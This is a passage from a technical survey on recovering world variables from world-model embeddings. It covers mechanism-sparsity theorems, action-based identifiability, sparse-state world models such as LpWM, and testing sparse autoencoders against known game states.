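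It assumes that the variables are independent once we know the past states and actions. The team's extended paper, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2026), includes a counterexample to show that this assumption is not enough. Here is a version for the table. Suppose an elastic band links the mug and the block, and the push $a$ acts on the mug:

$$p' = 0.6p + 0.3q + a + \varepsilon, \qquad q' = 0.3p + 0.6q + \varepsilon'$$

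The primes on $p$ and $q$ mark the next state, and the two noise terms are independent Gaussians of equal strength. In the rotated coordinates, the same world is

$$u' = 0.9u + 0.71a + \eta, \qquad v' = 0.3v - 0.71a + \eta'$$

The new noise terms are also independent, so both descriptions satisfy the assumption and fit any recording equally well. Counting all the links would favour the wrong description, because the positions need five (four between the variables and one from the push) and the rotated coordinates need four. Counting only the links from actions would favour the positions, which need one, while the rotated coordinates need two.

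One of Lachapelle and colleagues' theorems uses this second count. It requires the learned model to match the data exactly and have no more action links than the true model. A variable is then recoverable, up to order and a rescaling curve, if no other variable is affected by all the actions that affect it. Giving each variable its own action meets this condition. So do three actions that each move a different pair out of three objects, because any two of the pairs share exactly one object. Garfinkle and Hillar's grid of supports relied on the same kind of overlap. The method does not require knowing in advance which objects an action moves.

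Links between variables over time can also help separate the variables. For the tree, robot and ball, these links are enough even without the steering commands. But if the robot also follows the ball, so that each affects the other, the links alone leave the robot and the ball mixed.

The theorem also requires the influence of the actions to vary sufficiently, a condition that robots may easily violate. Suppose each of the three actions always moves its pair of variables by equal amounts, and the noise is again Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. The true variables have six action links, two per action. We can now choose new axes so that the first lies along the direction of the first action, the first two span the directions of the first two actions, and the third is at right angles to both. The first action then affects one new variable, the second affects two and the third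 affects three. This also makes six links, so counting links no longer favours the true variables.

The team tested its methods on synthetic data, where the true variables and links are available for comparison.

### Knowing which variables an action changed

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes more information. At each time step, it receives an image and a list of the variables someone intervened on, but not their new values. It assigns each coordinate of its representation to one variable or to a leftover group. It predicts each coordinate's next value from the whole previous state and only the list entry for that coordinate's variable.

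With enough data, this method recovers the part of each variable that the interventions change. Suppose a ball can be in either of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the other box without changing its position within the box. The method can link the ball's box to the intervention, but the position within the box goes into the leftover group. When a variable has several coordinates, such as the three for a location, the method does not determine their axes.

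The interventions must also differ enough to separate the variables. Lippe and colleagues prove that if two variables always receive interventions together, or never receive any, then in some cases no method can separate them. Their example is the rotation of two Gaussian variables, the horizontal and vertical positions of a ball.

In the main test, the method watched rendered videos of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting changed over time. Each variable had a 10% chance of an intervention at every step, independently of the others. The first score in the table is the share of a variable's variance that its own coordinates explain. The second measures overlap with the wrong variables:

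| Method | Match with the right variable | Overlap with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE, which uses the order of frames | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Adapted iVAE, which also uses the intervention list | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| CITRIS, trained from scratch | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| CITRIS, on a frozen autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The adapted iVAE had the same list and still mixed the variables, so the list alone is not enough to separate them. The main difference is that CITRIS lets each coordinate depend on only one list entry. Training also relied on an extra classifier, which is not part of the theory, to predict the interventions from the coordinates. Without it, the match for the version trained from scratch fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

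The method in the last row is the closest to a post-hoc dictionary. Lippe and colleagues first trained an ordinary autoencoder and froze it, then used the intervention list to train a reversible network that rearranges its code. Information about actions can therefore separate variables that a trained network has mixed, as long as the network has kept them. The match was still 0.94 on two object shapes missing from the reversible network's training data.

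A robot's log normally contains commands rather than a list of the variables they changed. BISCUIT, a later method by Lippe and others, needs only the commands. As the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes it, the method assumes that each variable has a hidden switch that shows whether the agent is interacting with it. A small network predicts the switches from the action and the previous frame's representation. The variables can be separated if each has its own pattern of interactions, which takes at least

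$$\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor + 2$$

different actions for $n$ variables. That is three actions for two variables and only 11 for a thousand, because the number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every added action. But more actions do not help if two variables always share a pattern, as a mug and the coffee in it might.

### Effects that depend on the state

A robot's command usually moves the mug only if the hand is touching it. A single causal graph for all situations must link the command to every object the hand could touch, so it may fail the condition on overlaps. A graph for just one situation may have only one link.

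Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* that using such temporary graphs can identify more than using the overall graph. Their theorem concerns fixed properties of a system rather than its changing states, and it involves no actions. One such property is a ball's mass, which affects the motion only during a collision. With the overall graph, a property may remain mixed with a second one if the second influences everything the first influences, whereas with temporary graphs this happens only if the second does so in every situation.

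Baumgartner and colleagues compared a model that learns one overall graph with a model that learns a graph for each situation, using four simulated systems and eight random seeds. In the two systems whose overall graph met the condition, both models recovered the properties almost perfectly, with correlations near 1. In the other two, a spring that went slack near the centre and a set of five colliding balls, only the model that learns a graph for each situation did so consistently. A standard transformer with no explicit sparsity penalty also did well on the colliding balls, which they attribute to its attention mechanism's natural tendency to focus on a few inputs.

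The same reasoning should apply to a robot that touches one object at a time, but the theorem does not cover that case. It also assumes that the number of properties is known.

### Pairs of images that share most variables

Sometimes a researcher can use actions without a log of them. For example, they can photograph the table before and after someone moves one object. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues study such pairs, in which some variables keep exactly the same values and the rest change, with different variables changing across pairs. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), the variables are then identifiable if we know how many changed in each pair, even if we don't know which. Locatello and colleagues also give a strategy for when the number varies and is unknown.

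Neighbouring video frames do not necessarily form such a pair, because the block might slide or jitter while someone pushes the mug, changing both positions. The push does not alter the block's transition rule, however. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) connects the methods by what they assume stays the same: a variable's value for paired images, and its transition rule for CITRIS and BISCUIT. In both cases, the learned coordinates must preserve whatever the true variables preserve. The paper derives 30 existing identifiability results from this principle and shows that the shared property need not come from a causal intervention.

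### A theorem for world models with actions

None of these methods is how researchers usually train a world model, which simply predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask what that kind of training recovers. They extend the theorem about LeJEPA to a world with the transition

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

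The matrix $A$ contains the effects of the present state and $B$ the effects of the actions. The states, actions and noise $\xi_t$ are Gaussian, and each variable is independent of the others within a frame and has variance 1. An unknown reversible function $g$ turns the state into an image $x_t$. The model has an encoder $h$, whose output must have the same standard Gaussian distribution as the state, and a predictor $F$. Training minimises

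$$E\,\lVert h(x_{t+1}) - F(h(x_t), a_t) \rVert^2$$

The theorem requires two quantities to be positive. The first, the representation margin, depends on how much of the next state is predictable. Let $R$ be the covariance matrix of $Az_t + Ba_t$, the part of the next state that the present state and action determine. Its eigenvalues are the predictable shares of variance along certain directions. The margin is the smallest eigenvalue minus the square of the largest:

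$$\gamma = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2$$

At most a fraction $\lambda_{\max}^2$ of the variance of any purely nonlinear term is predictable. The square comes from the same Hermite polynomials as in the LeJEPA proof. If $\gamma$ is positive, even the least predictable linear direction is more predictable than any purely nonlinear term, so the best encoder again outputs a rotated or reflected copy of the state.

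Suppose 90% of the next state's variance is predictable along one direction and 50% along the other. The margin is $0.5 - 0.9^2 = -0.31$, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The margin is also small when every direction is highly predictable. It is about 0.01 if the share is 99% in every direction, compared with 0.25 if the share is 50%. Training never quite reaches the lowest possible loss, and Zhang and colleagues' bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$. A smooth, easily predicted video may therefore leave the encoder poorly determined.

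Knowing the actions can make the margin positive. On the unlinked table from earlier, with correlations of 0.9 for the mug and 0.3 for the block, 81% of the variance in the mug's next position is predictable, but only 9% of the block's. The margin is $0.09 - 0.81^2 = -0.57$. Suppose logged pushes account for 70% of the variance in the block's random disturbances. Using the log raises the block's predictable share to 73% and the margin to $0.73 - 0.66 = 0.07$.

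### Actions that always follow from the state

The second quantity, the transition margin $\rho$, measures how much the actions vary when the state stays the same. It is the variance that remains in the least varied direction of action once we know the state. If both quantities are positive, training to the lowest possible loss gives

$$h(g(z)) = Qz, \qquad F(y, a) = QAQ^\top y + QBa$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The model then has both the state and the transition right, apart from the choice of axes. This includes the average effect of actions that were rare in the training data.

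The reason for the second condition is visible with a single variable. Suppose the true transition is $z' = 0.9z + a$ plus noise, and the behaviour policy always chooses $a = -0.4z$. In the data, $z'$ is therefore always $0.5z$ plus noise. Many models fit this perfectly, including one in which actions do nothing and one in which they work backwards:

| Model | Prediction for $z = 1$ and the usual action, $-0.4$ | Prediction for $z = 1$ and the action $1$ |
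|---|---|---|
| $z' = 0.9z + a$ (true) | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| $z' = 0.5z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $z' = 0.1z - a$ | 0.5 | −0.9 |

If a robot policy always takes its preferred action, recordings of it don't show what other actions would have done in the same situation. They may therefore be a poor basis for a world model that has to compare alternatives, and more data from the same policy would not help.

A little randomness in the actions makes the answer unique in theory, but the evidence for it may be weak. Suppose the policy adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its actions, so that $\rho = 0.01$. If the state has variance 1, the true model has a loss of 0.74, and the model in which actions do nothing has a loss of 0.75. Training could easily miss such a small difference. But if we test both models on actions that vary with a standard deviation of 1, the second model's extra error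 is 1, 100 times as large.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is possible in general. For any small $\delta$, some model has an extra error of $\delta$ on the training distribution and an error of $\delta/\rho$ on actions with variance 1 in every direction. This shows that a model can do this badly, but it is not an upper limit on every model's error or a prediction for a typical model.

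The experiments used two state variables, two action variables and four ways of distorting the state into an observation, such as twisting it into a spiral. The first set made the actions independent of the state and varied the representation margin. Errors in both the state and the transition fell as the less predictable direction became more predictable. The errors did not change abruptly where the margin crossed zero, so although a positive margin is sufficient for recovery, a slightly negative one need not prevent it.

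The next experiment kept the representation margin positive and varied how closely the actions followed the state. When the actions followed it exactly, the model recovered the state and predicted the results of the usual actions accurately, but made large errors for other actions. These errors shrank as the actions became more random. Each model then chose, from 210 candidate plans, the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to a goal. The chosen plan could end far from its predicted endpoint when the training actions had little randomness, but this error almost disappeared when they had ample randomness. Good predictions on recorded behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a world model represents actions correctly.

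### Using actions to remove the rotation

Zhang and colleagues' theorem leaves the rotation $Q$ unknown, but the predictor also contains the matrix $QB$, which can reveal it. Suppose each action moves exactly one variable. Each column of $B$ then has a single nonzero entry. If action $j$ moves variable $i$ by $b_j$, and $e_i$ is the axis of that variable, the matching column of $QB$ is

$$QB e_j = b_j\,Q e_i$$

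The vector $Qe_i$ is the direction that represents variable $i$ in the embedding, so each column of $QB$ points along the direction of the variable its action moves. Because $Q$ preserves length, rescaling the column to length one and taking its dot product with the embedding gives the variable up to sign.

For example, suppose the embedding contains $u$ and $v$ instead of the two positions. A push of one unit moves the mug by 0.3 or the block by 0.5. The learned matrix is

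$$QB = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & 0.35 \\ -0.21 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column has the direction $(0.71, -0.71)$. Its dot product with the embedding is $(u - v)/\sqrt 2$, which equals $p$. The second column gives $q$ in the same way. If every variable has such an action, this method recovers the variables up to order and sign, rather than only up to rotation. If two or more variables have no action, their axes can still rotate among themselves.

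The learned matrix can sometimes show that the assumption is false. A rotation preserves angles, so actions that each move a different variable must have perpendicular columns. If one action moves only the mug and the other moves both objects equally, the columns are 45 degrees apart. But perpendicular columns do not prove the assumption, because pushing both objects the same way and pushing them apart also produce them. With those actions, the calculation would return $u$ and $v$, so a researcher still needs outside knowledge of what the actions do.

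The method also needs a large enough transition margin. In the example where actions seem to do nothing, the learned version of $QB$ is zero, so it contains no directions even though the embedding is correct.

### What a sparse autoencoder inherits

An ordinary SAE fitted to these embeddings does not get this benefit. It is trained on the embeddings but not on the actions between them, and the Gaussian embeddings have no preferred axes. The information that separates the variables is in how the predictor responds to actions.

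Instead fitting the SAE to the predictor's output, $Q(Az + Ba)$, would not solve the problem. This output depends on the action, but the SAE receives only the sum. In Zhang and colleagues' setting the sum is also Gaussian, so its distribution does not reveal the true axes either.

Researchers can still use actions to check a finished SAE by holding the embedding fixed, changing one action, and measuring how the predicted embedding changes. If the action moves only the mug, the change should lie along the atom of any feature thought to represent the mug's position. A mismatch would mean that the atom is wrong, that the predictor has learned the action's effect badly, or that the action moves something else as well. A match would support the claim that the feature corresponds to a world variable, but it would not show that later computation uses the feature.

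### Dictionaries of differences

A dictionary can also be trained on the changes themselves. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They take pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", and subtract one text's activation from the other's. Each description involves five concepts, but only three differ between the two. Their sparse shift autoencoder reconstructs the difference in activations from as few features as possible.

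If the activations are a linear mixture of the concepts, $h = Az$, then the difference between two activations is

$$\tilde h - h = A(\tilde z - z)$$

Any concept that never changes within a pair drops out, so a model may store far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the concepts that change do not outnumber the dimensions and have linearly independent directions. The encoder has no ReLU, so a single feature can represent the mug's movement in both directions.

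Joshi and colleagues first prove that perfect reconstruction recovers the changes up to an invertible linear map, provided they span all the relevant directions. Limiting the average number of active features to the true average then gives recovery up to order and scale, under two further conditions:

- **Enough separate changes.** For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them include changes in all the others.
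- **Freely varying amounts.** When several concepts change together, their amounts must vary independently enough to fill some volume.

The condition can hold even if most concepts change in every pair. If ten objects are on the table and nine move each time, it holds as long as each object stays still in some pair. But if the mug and the block always move together, no pair separates them. The paper reports recovering individual concepts on several language datasets and models.

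In practice, training limits the sum of the features' sizes, because the number of active features is hard to optimise directly. This can change which axes training favours. Suppose one or both of the objects move in each pair, by independent amounts that are uniform between $-1$ and $1$. Minimising the number of active features favours the true axes over the diagonals whenever only one object moves in some pairs. Minimising the sum of their sizes favours the true axes only if both objects move in fewer than about 78% of pairs. The average sum is 0.5 for the true axes and 0.71 for the diagonals when one object moves, and 1 and 0.94 respectively when both do.

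A world model makes suitable pairs easy to produce. A researcher can start from one embedding $y$ and ask for two predictions with different actions. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the difference is

$$F(y, a) - F(y, a') = QB(a - a')$$

Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels both the starting state and the noise, which would not happen with neighbouring video frames. If the researcher varies one action at a time and each action moves one variable, every difference lies along a true axis. A dictionary trained on these differences would recover those axes without labels for which action caused which difference. However, the differences include any mistakes the model makes when predicting the effects of actions. A model that predicted the reverse of each action's effect would give the right axis with the wrong sign, and with several variables it could give the wrong axis.

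### One action that moves many variables

A robot command usually changes several variables at once. Turning an arm's shoulder moves the elbow, the hand, anything in the hand and their shadows. If the hand and a mug always move by the same amount, the sparsest dictionary merges them into one atom, as it did with the mug and the block.

Collecting data in which the hand moves without the mug would separate the two. If the robot sometimes opens its hand and leaves the mug on the table, the same shoulder command moves the hand but not the mug. This provides the separate changes that Joshi and colleagues require, without adding any new commands. These data would not separate the hand from its shadow, because that would require a moving lamp or some other change in the lighting. An SAE fitted to changes in a robot's state would have the same limitation.

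Rotation causes a further problem because the same action can change the activations in many directions. Suppose a network stores a joint's angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A turn of 10 degrees from 0 degrees changes the activation by $(-0.02, 0.17)$. The same turn from 90 degrees changes it by $(-0.17, -0.02)$, at right angles to the first change. Across all starting angles, the turn produces changes in every direction in the plane, so no single atom can represent it. Forward-VAE avoids this by representing an action as a matrix that rotates the current state, whereas each atom in a dictionary of differences can only add a fixed direction to it.

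## World models trained to have sparse states

Gaussian embeddings have no preferred axes for a sparse autoencoder to find. One response is to train the world model itself to have sparse states, so that no dictionary has to be fitted afterwards. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) built such a model and argue that its states are easier to predict and interpret.

### How LpWM is trained

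LpWM is an action-conditioned joint-embedding model. An encoder turns each frame into a code $z_t$, and a predictor computes the next code from the action and the latest code, or the latest three. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z_{t+1})$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted code and $z_{t+1}$ is the code of the frame that actually follows. The encoder ends in a ReLU, so no coordinate is negative and many are exactly zero. As with an SAE, the support is the set of active coordinates.

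As in LeJEPA, the regulariser $\mathcal{R}$ prevents collapse to a single code by pulling the codes towards a target distribution. In the default target, each coordinate is an independent sample from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with negative values replaced by zero, so half the coordinates are zero on average. The regulariser projects a batch of codes and a batch of target samples onto random directions. For each direction, it sorts the two sets of projections and penalises the differences between the sorted lists.

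The dense comparison model is LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (2026). It has no final ReLU, and its target is the same Gaussian as LeJEPA's.

A target distribution does not determine which variables the code keeps. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a test of LeWM on a task with two balls, only one of which the actions control. Distances between codes correlated at 0.40 with differences in the uncontrolled ball's position, and at about zero with differences in the controlled ball's position. The codes were well spread out, as the regulariser requires, but distances between them were a poor guide for planning.

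A sparse target similarly leaves open which states set a coordinate to zero. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be anywhere on the track, and a coordinate that depends on its position must be zero half the time. The coordinate could be zero when the mug is on the left half of the track, on the right half, or on every other centimetre, and its distribution could match the target in each case. Only the prediction loss or the network's architecture can favour one of these options over the others.

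The share of zeros is also mostly a design choice. The regulariser comes from *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to image recognition. The expected share of active coordinates is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and scale of the target distribution before negative values are set to zero, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function for the chosen shape. Changing the target varied the share of active coordinates from 87% to 1% on the same set of images. The sparsity that a regulariser imposes is therefore not evidence that the world's variables are sparse.

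### Linear transitions on an arbitrary grid

Kuang and colleagues motivate LpWM with a proposition about one-hot codes, in which exactly one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. The system must be Lipschitz, meaning that for any given action, two states a distance $r$ apart lead to next states at most $Lr$ apart. The state space must also be closed and bounded. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a one-hot code, with a matrix $P(a)$ for each action, such that

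$$z_{t+1} = P(a_t)\,z_t$$

predicts the next state with an error of at most $(L+1)\varepsilon$.

The proof divides the state space into cells and picks a centre for each, so that every state is within $\varepsilon$ of its cell's centre. The code marks the current cell. For each action, the matrix sends a cell to whichever cell its centre would land in. Replacing the true state with the centre causes an error of at most $L\varepsilon$ after the transition, and rounding the result to a new centre adds at most $\varepsilon$. For $d$ variables between 0 and 1 and a regular grid of $N$ cells, this gives

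$$\text{error} \le \frac{\sqrt d}{2}(L+1)\,N^{-1/d}$$

Suppose the mug's track runs from 0 to 1 and has four cells, with centres at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A push moves the mug 0.25 to the right unless it reaches the end first. The matrix for this push is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A mug at 0.2 moves to 0.45. The code moves from the first cell to the second, which predicts 0.375, an error of 0.075.

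If a push moves the mug by only 0.1, a mug at the centre of any cell stays in that cell. The matrix is then the identity, so the transitions are perfectly linear, but pushes never move the predicted mug. After five pushes, a mug that started at 0.125 is at 0.625, but the prediction is still 0.125.

A finer grid solves this, but the number of cells needed grows quickly with the number of variables. With $L = 1$, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 100 cells for one variable, 20,000 for two and $10^{25}$ for ten. Kuang and colleagues therefore treat the one-hot code as an ideal case and use codes with many active coordinates as a practical substitute.

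A sparse code can make the dynamics simple without dividing the world where the dynamics change, because the proposition's proof works for any cells that are small enough. We could shift the grid by half a cell, or align it with the diagonals $p+q$ and $q-p$ instead of the two positions, and the transitions would still be linear with the same error bound. Even in a grid aligned with the positions, each coordinate stands for one combination of mug position and block position, so no coordinate represents the mug alone.

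The proposition also does not explain the results for the simplest predictors that Kuang and colleagues tested. It uses a different matrix for each action, whereas those predictors add a term $Ba_t$ that does not depend on the state. Adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce the effect of a push on the grid, because a push has to switch on the second coordinate if the mug is in the first cell and the third coordinate if it is in the second cell.

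### Planning with simpler predictors

The main experiments measure how complex a predictor has to be for planning to work. The planner encodes the current frame and an image of the goal, then samples 300 action sequences. It keeps the 30 whose predicted final codes are closest to the goal's code, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this 30 times. In closed-loop tests, it carries out part of the plan, encodes the new frame and plans again.

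In Wall, an agent has to pass through a doorway. Even a linear predictor that used only the latest code succeeded almost every time, with dense or sparse codes. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, which is harder to predict. The table shows the results there, for codes with 384 to 4,096 coordinates:

| Predictor | Advantage of sparse codes in planning success |
|---|---|
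| Linear, from the latest code | None, as both fail |
| Linear, from the latest three codes | 11 to 23 points |
| The same with a hidden layer | 24 to 57 points |
| The same with matrices that depend on the state | 36 to 45 points |
| Transformer with one or six layers | About none |

So sparse codes helped only when the predictor was neither too weak for the task nor powerful enough to handle dense codes. When Kuang and colleagues regularised the dense model with VICReg instead, LpWM outperformed it with the six-layer transformer too. They suggest that VICReg protects less well against collapse because it constrains only variances and covariances.

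Kuang and colleagues trained one model for each combination of settings and reported the best combination, but chance variation between training runs probably does not explain the larger gaps. In *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026) trained the standard LeWM on PushT three times and found a success rate of 94.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Results may vary more with simpler predictors, but a gap of 57 points would still be hard to attribute to chance.

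A more serious problem is that LpWM's predictors end in a ReLU and LeWM's do not, so the sparse model's "linear" predictor is not strictly linear. Some of LpWM's advantage may come from the ReLU rather than from the sparse codes.

The codes are also much less sparse than those of a typical SAE. On average, 28% to 63% of the coordinates were active, depending on the predictor and the size of the code. The sparsest code had more than 100 of its 384 coordinates active, while the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained had 40 of 4,096 active.

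### A room with known zones

To see what the support represents, Kuang and colleagues used a simulated world called Piecewise. A dot moves around an open room divided into four or nine square zones, each of which adds its own constant drift $b$:

$$\mathbf{p}_{t+1} = \mathbf{p}_t + \text{speed}\cdot a_t + b_{\text{zone}}$$

They trained a version of LpWM with 192 coordinates, placed the dot at 400 positions and compared the supports using the Jaccard index, the number of coordinates active at both positions divided by the number active at either. Similarity to a reference position was high within its zone and dropped sharply at the zone's borders. This was true even when the images didn't show the zones, so the model must have learned the borders from how the dot moved.

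A linear classifier given only the support (which coordinates were active) identified the zone with 94% to 99% accuracy. The sizes of the active coordinates gave a better estimate of the dot's position than the support did. Kuang and colleagues call such a code mode-factored, meaning that the support encodes the zone and the sizes encode the position within it.

The classifier's accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a code that ignores the zones could produce the same accuracy. Suppose we cut a room with four zones into 95 vertical and 95 horizontal strips and assign a coordinate to each strip, 190 in total. Exactly two coordinates are active at any position. The zone borders run through the middle strips, so a classifier would sometimes be wrong there, but it would still be right for 99% of positions.

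The sharp drop in similarity is better evidence, because the strip code would show no special change at the zone borders. A stronger test would be to move the borders, retrain the model and check whether the supports change accordingly.

A support that follows the zones exactly is still a weaker result than having one coordinate per variable. For example, one coordinate could be active in the left half of the room and another in the top half. Together they would identify all four zones, but neither would represent a single zone, so switching one off would not correspond to removing a particular zone's drift.

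The sparse model also planned better in this world. With four zones and randomly chosen goals, it succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 65% for LeWM. With nine zones, the rates were 59% and 50%. Both models used the six-layer transformer here, so the sparse model can keep its advantage even with a powerful predictor. When the goals came from recorded episodes, both models succeeded more than 99% of the time.

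### Two ways to divide the cube task

In the cube task, a simulated robot arm moves a cube. Here there are no zones, but the dynamics change when the gripper touches the cube. Kuang and colleagues measured how much the support changed from one frame to the next and how closely this tracked events in the scene. They then added a penalty on changes between consecutive codes:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(z_{t,i},\, z_{t+1,i})}{\sum_i \max(z_{t,i},\, z_{t+1,i})}$$

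The penalty is a smooth version of one minus the Jaccard index. It had a large effect on the correlations:

| Correlation of support changes with | Without the penalty | With a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arm motion | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Cube motion | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Gripper contact | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Planning success did not change, although the two codes divided the same dynamics differently. Someone studying the first code would probably conclude that its support detects arm motion, while someone studying the second might conclude that it detects the cube being moved. Both descriptions concern real events, and planning success gives no reason to prefer either description.

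The difference came from an assumption the researchers added, that the support should change rarely. Penalising changes in the support favours the cube, which moves only when something moves it, over the arm, which moves much of the time. In a task where the important variable changes quickly, the same penalty could make the support a worse guide to it. Kuang and colleagues conclude that sparsity alone may not make changes in the support correspond to meaningful events.

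As Kuang and colleagues acknowledge, the planning test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since the goals were only 25 steps away. But Zhu and colleagues raised LeWM's success rate on the cube task from 76.7% to 87.3% by penalising changes of direction in the path of the codes over time. This suggests that there is room for improvement on this task, and that at least some changes to the code affect planning.

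The correlations also show when the support changes, but not which coordinates change or whether the predictor uses them. Kuang and colleagues use probes and correlations over whole supports, and do not edit single coordinates or compare coordinates between training runs.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on LeWM came closer to testing whether a variable is used. They fitted a linear formula with a constant term to the model's predicted changes, and it explained between 12.7% and 63.1% of the variation. Then, without retraining the model, they strengthened or weakened the part of its response to actions that the formula did not capture. This changed which plans the planner chose and how often it reached the goal, by amounts that varied between tasks. The planner therefore depends on that part of the response, although that part is not a single variable. A similar experiment could be run on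 LpWM by switching off the coordinates that become active at contact and checking whether the predicted cube stops following the gripper.

### Models that reproduce the true dynamics

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a faithful world model by two conditions. Predicting the next code must give the same result as encoding what happens next, and different states must have different codes. The paper tests LeWM and two agents trained with rewards, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three simple control tasks. When the models learned from images, high reward did not imply accurate prediction. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward had a correlation of −0.11 with the accuracy of predictions 30 steps ahead.

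Agents like these choose actions with separate networks, which can compensate for bad predictions. LpWM's planner relies entirely on the predictor, so its success is better evidence that the predictions are accurate. But even a perfectly faithful model can have mixed coordinates, because a rotated copy of the state also satisfies both conditions.

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, aimed to build a faithful model without using rewards. Its predictor computes how fast the code is changing and adds up these changes over time:

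$$\hat z_{n+1} = \hat z_n + \Delta t\,\hat f(\hat z_n, a_n)$$

Training compares the predictions with the encoded frames over 10 to 40 steps instead of one, so the loss includes errors that build up over time. After one second, the predicted codes explained 96% to 98% of the variance of the encoded frames, compared with 37% to 51% for similar models trained on single steps. The better version scored 826 out of 1,000 at swinging up a pendulum and 895 at reaching with an arm. It scored 232 at swinging up a pole on a cart from images, where DreamerV3 scored 899.

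Accurate predictions on recorded data did not guarantee good planning either. On the arm task, LeWM's predictions explained 95% of the variance after one second, yet its planner reached only 15% of goals 25 steps away. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from random actions. The planner evaluates states that are rare in such data, where the predictions may be poor.

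World2vec is meant to recover the state only up to an affine map, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. After the best affine alignment, the codes from separate training runs explained about 96% of each other's variance. LeWM's codes agreed more closely, at 99.5%, but its predictions after one second explained none of the variance in the same comparison. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence of accurate dynamics, and it does not show that individual coordinates match, because the alignment can mix them.

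Schmidt and colleagues also tried to recover equations, using 71 chaotic systems. They mapped each system's state to 50 numbers with a nonlinear function and fitted polynomial equations for the dynamics. A penalty kept most coefficients small, so the sparsity was in the equations rather than in the states. As they added more random noise to the systems' motion, the share of the state's variance that an affine map could recover rose from about 70% to 97% for the median system. The noise made the states vary in directions that were rare without it.

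For one system, they wrote the learned equations in terms of the original variables, which required fitting the affine map to the true states. Where the true states are unknown, this map can't be fitted, so the equations would describe an unknown mixture of the variables. Choosing the mixture with the shortest equations might help, but the shortest description can belong to the wrong coordinates, as in the example of the mug and block joined by an elastic band.

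*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) presents A-JEPA, which is designed to recover the individual variables without sparse states. Its theorem guarantees recovery, up to the order of the variables and a rescaling curve for each, if the actions change the transitions in enough different ways, which takes at least $2d+1$ actions for $d$ variables. In simulations, the average correlation between the true variables and their matched coordinates rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty.

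In four environments with images, A-JEPA's coordinates matched the true variables better than those of LeWM and PLDM, another dense model. In one of them, a nonlinear decoder recovered 98.9% of the state's variance from PLDM's code, but PLDM's coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the variables they were matched to.

If the noise is Gaussian, the theorem requires actions to change both the average outcome of the transitions and how noisy they are. If each push moves the mug by a fixed distance without changing the noise, the theorem gives no guarantee for the table, however many different pushes the data contain. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, recovery was worse when actions could change only the average outcome or only the noise.

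## Sparse autoencoders tested on networks with known states

Few networks are designed to have sparse states, as LpWM is. Researchers who fit an SAE to an ordinary network usually don't know which variables the network should contain. In games, puzzles and simulations, however, the program records the full state at every step, so researchers can compare each feature with a list of world variables.

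### Scoring features against a game board

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. Neither model was shown the board, but earlier work had found that a probe can read the position from their activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared the features with yes-or-no properties of the board. Chess has 768 of these properties, one for each of 12 types of piece on each of 64 squares.

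A feature counts as a "yes" when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its largest value. Its precision $P$ is the share of its yeses that are correct, and its recall $R$ is the share of true cases that it catches. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The first of two metrics, coverage, is the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for a property, averaged over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, rebuilds the board from all the features that have a precision of at least 95% for some property. A feature for a common group of pieces can therefore help with reconstruction even though it matches no single piece well.

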